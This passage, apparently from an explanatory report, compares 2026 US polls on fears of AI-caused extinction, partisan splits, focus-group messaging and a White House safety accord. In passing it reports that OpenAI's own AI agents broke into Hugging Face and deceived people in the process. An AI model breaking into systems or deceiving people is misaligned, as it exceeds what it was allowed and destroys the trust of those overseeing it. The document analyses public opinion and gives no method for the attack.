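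News of the break-in took longer to reach people. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups on 13 and 20 August, about a month after the attack, and most participants had not heard of it. Many Americans may have first learned of it from coverage of Amodei's essay, because reporters used the break-in as an example of what he feared.

### Seven polls with different questions

Politico's poll, run by the London research firm Public First (not the American campaign network of the same name), began the day after Amodei's essay came out. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. In the poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow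 development rather than stop it.

Two polls taken within weeks of each other produced the figures furthest apart. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported that 33% saw a high risk of extinction in a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos. The table also includes a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, and a YouGov poll from *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Quotation marks show published wording.

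| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September; 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | "Almost certain" 17%, "significant" 20%, moderate 26% |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Will AI models act on their own to harm people? | Most were worried |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September; 1,277 adults | Have AI companies gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society? | 73% worried that they had not |
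| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | How serious are the risks of AI? | "Very serious": Democrats 53%, independents 45%, Republicans 29% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival"? | Very 38%, somewhat 35% |
| AP-NORC | Published before the midterms | How fast is AI developing? | "Too fast" 64%, "about right" 27%, "too slow" 8% |
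| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October; 2,545 adults | How great is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | "High risk" 33% |

Quinnipiac's 73% and ABC's 33% can both be right because people can worry about something without thinking it's likely. Suppose that, of 100 people, 33 think the risk of extinction is high and worry about it, 40 think the risk is low or moderate but worry because so much is at stake, and 27 don't worry. Quinnipiac would count 73 of them as concerned, and ABC would count 33 as seeing a high risk.

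The polls differ much less on the size of the most worried group. Quinnipiac found that 38% were very concerned, and Politico found that 37% called the destruction of humanity a significant risk or almost certain, both close to ABC's 33%. A newspaper could therefore report that "most" Americans fear extinction or that "a third" do, depending on whether it counted the people in the middle.

Of the five risks in ABC's published results, extinction was the one that the fewest respondents rated as high. The share who saw a high risk was 73% for hacking, 65% for the loss of many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% for greater inequality. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose between two dangers, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

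Wording also affected answers about policy. Politico asked people to choose between pausing development because AI was "good enough" and continuing for its benefits, and 48% chose the pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause when the only alternative is to continue probably want something in between.

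The 17% who told Politico that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity are hard to take literally, since anyone who believed that would presumably vote on little else. The Argument, a political magazine, surveyed 3,008 voters in late May and early June. About a quarter thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results for the magazine, feared that only a crisis would make voters care more about the issue. The break-in came a month later, but none of the autumn polls in the table included a question ranking AI against other issues.

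### Questions asked more than once

Most of the figures above come from new questions, so they cannot show whether the break-in or the warnings changed opinion. A few pollsters did repeat earlier questions. The most relevant is how concerned people are that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a survey of 20,810 adults taken twelve days after the date of the pause letter, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov asked again that November, 43% were. In a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024 with the same wording, the share was 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. Fear of extinction seems to have faded after 2023.

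By September 2026, worry about AI ending humanity had risen sharply, but only among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares the answers of liberals and conservatives with those from 2023. The next table adds repeated questions from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos.

| Question | First reading | Middle reading | Latest reading |
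|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | | 61% (September 2026) |
| YouGov: the same, conservatives | 45% (2023) | | 44% (September 2026) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023) | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Gallup: AI will reduce the number of US jobs | 75% (2023) | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
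| Reuters/Ipsos: AI has a negative impact on society | | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |

The 19-point rise among liberals is too large to be chance. A national sample of 1,000 might include 300 liberals, and with groups that small, sampling alone could produce a change of about eight points. But YouGov's polls were three years apart, so the rise could have come at any time in between.

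Quinnipiac's question comes closest to a before-and-after test of the summer, and the answers barely changed. The share who expected more harm than good rose 11 points in the year before the break-in, then fell two points between March and September, well within the margin of error (3.3 points in March). The three-point Reuters/Ipsos increase is also too small to distinguish from chance, though 39% was the highest figure since that series began in March.

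Americans were also complaining about the speed of AI before the summer. In February, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). AP-NORC's figure in the autumn was nearly the same, at 64%. A large national shift would probably have shown up despite the differences in wording and panels.

Americans had thus turned against AI in general before July, and the break-in and the warnings added little to that. They may still have made people more afraid of extinction, because someone who already disliked AI for taking jobs could begin to fear extinction too without changing their answer about harm and good. To find out, researchers would need polls that asked about extinction just before the break-in and just after the warnings. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence*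 (2026) describes a survey that finished on 19 July, the day before OpenAI identified the attackers as its own agents. The survey repeated questions from the spring, so another round would help show whether general attitudes to AI have changed since.

### Did Trump's dismissal divide opinion?

Cues from political leaders are an obvious explanation for the split between liberals and conservatives. Trump told his supporters that the danger was a hoax, which may have kept them calm while everyone else became alarmed. If such cues fully explained the split, the gap should have opened in September 2026, when he made these remarks, and Republicans' views should have changed more than Democrats'.

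The gap seems to be older than that, though the evidence conflicts. In May 2023, Republicans were more worried than Democrats. Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds* reports that 70% of Donald Trump's voters and 60% of Joe Biden's thought AI threatens humanity. In data from October 2025, Clearer Thinking found no significant link between people's politics and their overall concern about AI.

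Two polls from early 2026 differ on whether Republicans worry more about technology than other voters do. In a YouGov survey in March, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. But in the poll reported in Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, taken at almost the same time, 58% of Republicans and 63% of very conservative voters were highly concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters. Perhaps conservatives worry more about losing control to AI than about extinction.

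By the autumn, Democrats were more worried than Republicans in every poll that published a breakdown by party. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Politico found a smaller gap, with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk. In both groups, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Most of the gap came from people who called the risk "significant", who made up 26% of Harris's voters and 17% of Trump's.

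The best sign that Republicans followed a cue from Trump is in their answers about how fast AI is advancing. In a survey that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's autumn poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so. The share fell only among Republicans, as one would expect if they were following Trump, though some of the fall may be because different organisations ran the polls.

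Republicans do not seem to have followed Trump at all on regulation. In February and March, 53% of them thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). In October, after weeks of Trump dismissing the warnings, ABC's figure was 54%. But 80% of Republicans who identified with his MAGA movement approved of how he was handling AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans.

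Cues also fail to explain conservatives' steady answers to YouGov. Trump may have cancelled out a rise in worry that the news would otherwise have caused, or the news may not have moved them. Bannon was telling the same people that the danger was real. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing some Republicans Trump's remark, others Bannon's, and a third group neither, then asking them all how worried they are.

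The cue may have had the opposite effect on liberals, since people who dislike Trump may distrust what he promotes. He has supported fast AI development and data centres since well before September, and in Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats were already very concerned about AI, compared with 28% of Republicans. This would fit a split that grew gradually as AI became associated with his government. In April, ABC found voters about evenly divided over which party they trusted more to handle AI. By October, Democrats led by 26% to 19%, though about half of Americans trusted neither.

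### Focus groups before and after the full story

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) compares two ways of arguing that AI could cause a catastrophe. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a script as they listen to it. Engagious tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August.

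In the first round, the script told participants to worry because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run companies building AI, were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Both groups still supported the six policies in the script, including government safety tests, compulsory reports of dangerous incidents, and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Engagious saw this as evidence that people can want rules for AI without believing in a catastrophe.

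More details of the attack on Hugging Face came out between the rounds. Engagious removed the three executives from the script and described the break-in instead, including the agents' deception. The new script had "a sizable persuasive effect", and many participants were horrified. They compared the attack to *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to the general idea of more rules. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

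An actual event is plausibly more persuasive than a businessman's prediction. The result also fits AI Impacts' earlier poll, in which an appeal to expert opinion was the least effective argument. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It added an admission that AI risk sounded like science fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people "dumber", which had been poorly received, with one that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have improved reactions in the second round, as could news about AI in the intervening weeks, even though few participants had heard of the break-in.

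The groups were also probably small. Engagious gives no numbers, but focus groups often have around ten people, which would make about 20 conservatives in each round. Two or three talkative participants could change the mood of a group. Engagious does not name a client either, so readers cannot tell who wanted to know which messages would win support for safety rules. The firm also tested a script in favour of rapid AI development and found its arguments weak, but a script by the industry's advertisers might have been more persuasive.

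A larger experiment could settle the question cheaply by randomly assigning a few thousand people to read the executives' warnings, an account of the break-in, or neither, and keeping the rest of the text the same.

### Jobs, data centres and personal use

People had many reasons to dislike AI that were unrelated to rogue agents. According to Quinnipiac University, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. In *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, Balara (2026) reported for Fox News that 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 56% thought it hurt job creation. In May, Axios reported in *An AI hate wave is here* that negative views of AI had risen 16 points in three years, from 34% to just over 50%.

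Worry about jobs could also help explain why liberals' views changed and conservatives' did not. In the Annenberg survey, 50% of employed Democrats worried about losing their jobs or some of their hours because of AI, compared with 32% of Republicans. Someone who is angry with AI companies about work may give a gloomy answer to any question about AI, including one about extinction.

Data centres are a less likely cause. In ABC's October poll, 72% of Americans opposed one in their own community, including 58% of Republicans. Since only 33% saw a high risk of extinction, at least 39% opposed a local data centre without seeing that risk. Opponents in Quinnipiac's March poll cited electricity costs, water use and noise. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as "two distinct channels of opposition"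 to AI. The ABC figures support this for many opponents of data centres, but dislike of data centres could still spread to AI itself.

People's own experience of AI may also matter. In 2023, YouGov found that 37% of people who never used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 63% of those who used them somewhat or very often. Quinnipiac found that the share who had never used AI fell from 33% to 27% in the year to March 2026. Even if all these new users had gone straight from the lower level of concern to the higher one, the effect on national opinion would have been small:

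0.06 × (63 − 37) = 1.6 percentage points

The calculation is also valid only if using AI causes the worry, but people who follow technology closely may both use AI more and hear more about its dangers. Conservatives have been trying chatbots too, so personal use does not explain why only liberals became more afraid.

### Are the companies' warnings marketing?

Some critics of the industry share Trump's doubts about the warnings. They think executives talk about extinction to advertise their products, since a machine that could end the world would seem extraordinarily capable and worth investing in. A slowdown could also protect the companies already in the lead. In a Politico poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

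Americans are suspicious of the companies in other ways. In May, 78% told CBS News (2026) that AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, and 78% said the companies were trying to replace human workers. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But distrust of business does not easily explain why conservatives in the Engagious groups rejected the executives' warnings. Gallup found that Republicans were the most likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, though only 35% did.

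Several facts count against the charge. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares in the company had vested, as NDTV reported, so he had nothing to gain from making its models sound powerful. Public fear has also hurt the companies. Local opposition led to a record number of cancelled data centres in the first three months of 2026, according to Axios, although fear of extinction was probably not the main reason for the opposition. OpenAI lost time to its rivals when it paused training in August and September. The break-in was also real. Hugging Face disclosed it first, and METR, which is independent of OpenAI, investigated it.

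None of this rules out a commercial motive for Amodei, Altman or Musk. An executive can sincerely fear AI and also notice that this fear impresses investors, but Politico made people choose between sincere fear and commercial motive. Even the break-in story could appeal to customers who want software that finds security holes.

The public can judge the danger without settling the executives' motives. A warning or reassurance from someone with a stake in the matter is weak evidence by itself, whether or not it is sincere. Logs of what the agents did at Hugging Face are much better evidence. Joshua Rothman, a New Yorker writer, argued in an interview for the radio programme *On the Media*, summarised in WNYC's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, that people risk misunderstanding AI whether they exaggerate its power or play it down.

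### What the accord required

The White House accord of 29 September was the federal government's most visible response to the warnings. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to maintain internal safety controls, hire an outside auditor and make a committee of each company's board responsible for safety. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

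The accord requires nothing by law, and most Americans wanted more than that. In Quinnipiac's poll, published the next day, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. In ABC's poll, which began ten days after the signing, two-thirds of respondents still thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, nearly the same share that Annenberg had found in the spring. Two-thirds also disapproved of how Trump was handling the issue.

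Public opinion may have encouraged Trump to hold the signing five weeks before an election, but the terms look more like the companies' own ideas. Amodei had asked for outside evaluators 17 days earlier, and Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment to them. Congress could have made such checks compulsory, but it had little opportunity to act while the public was paying attention because the House was in recess until November.
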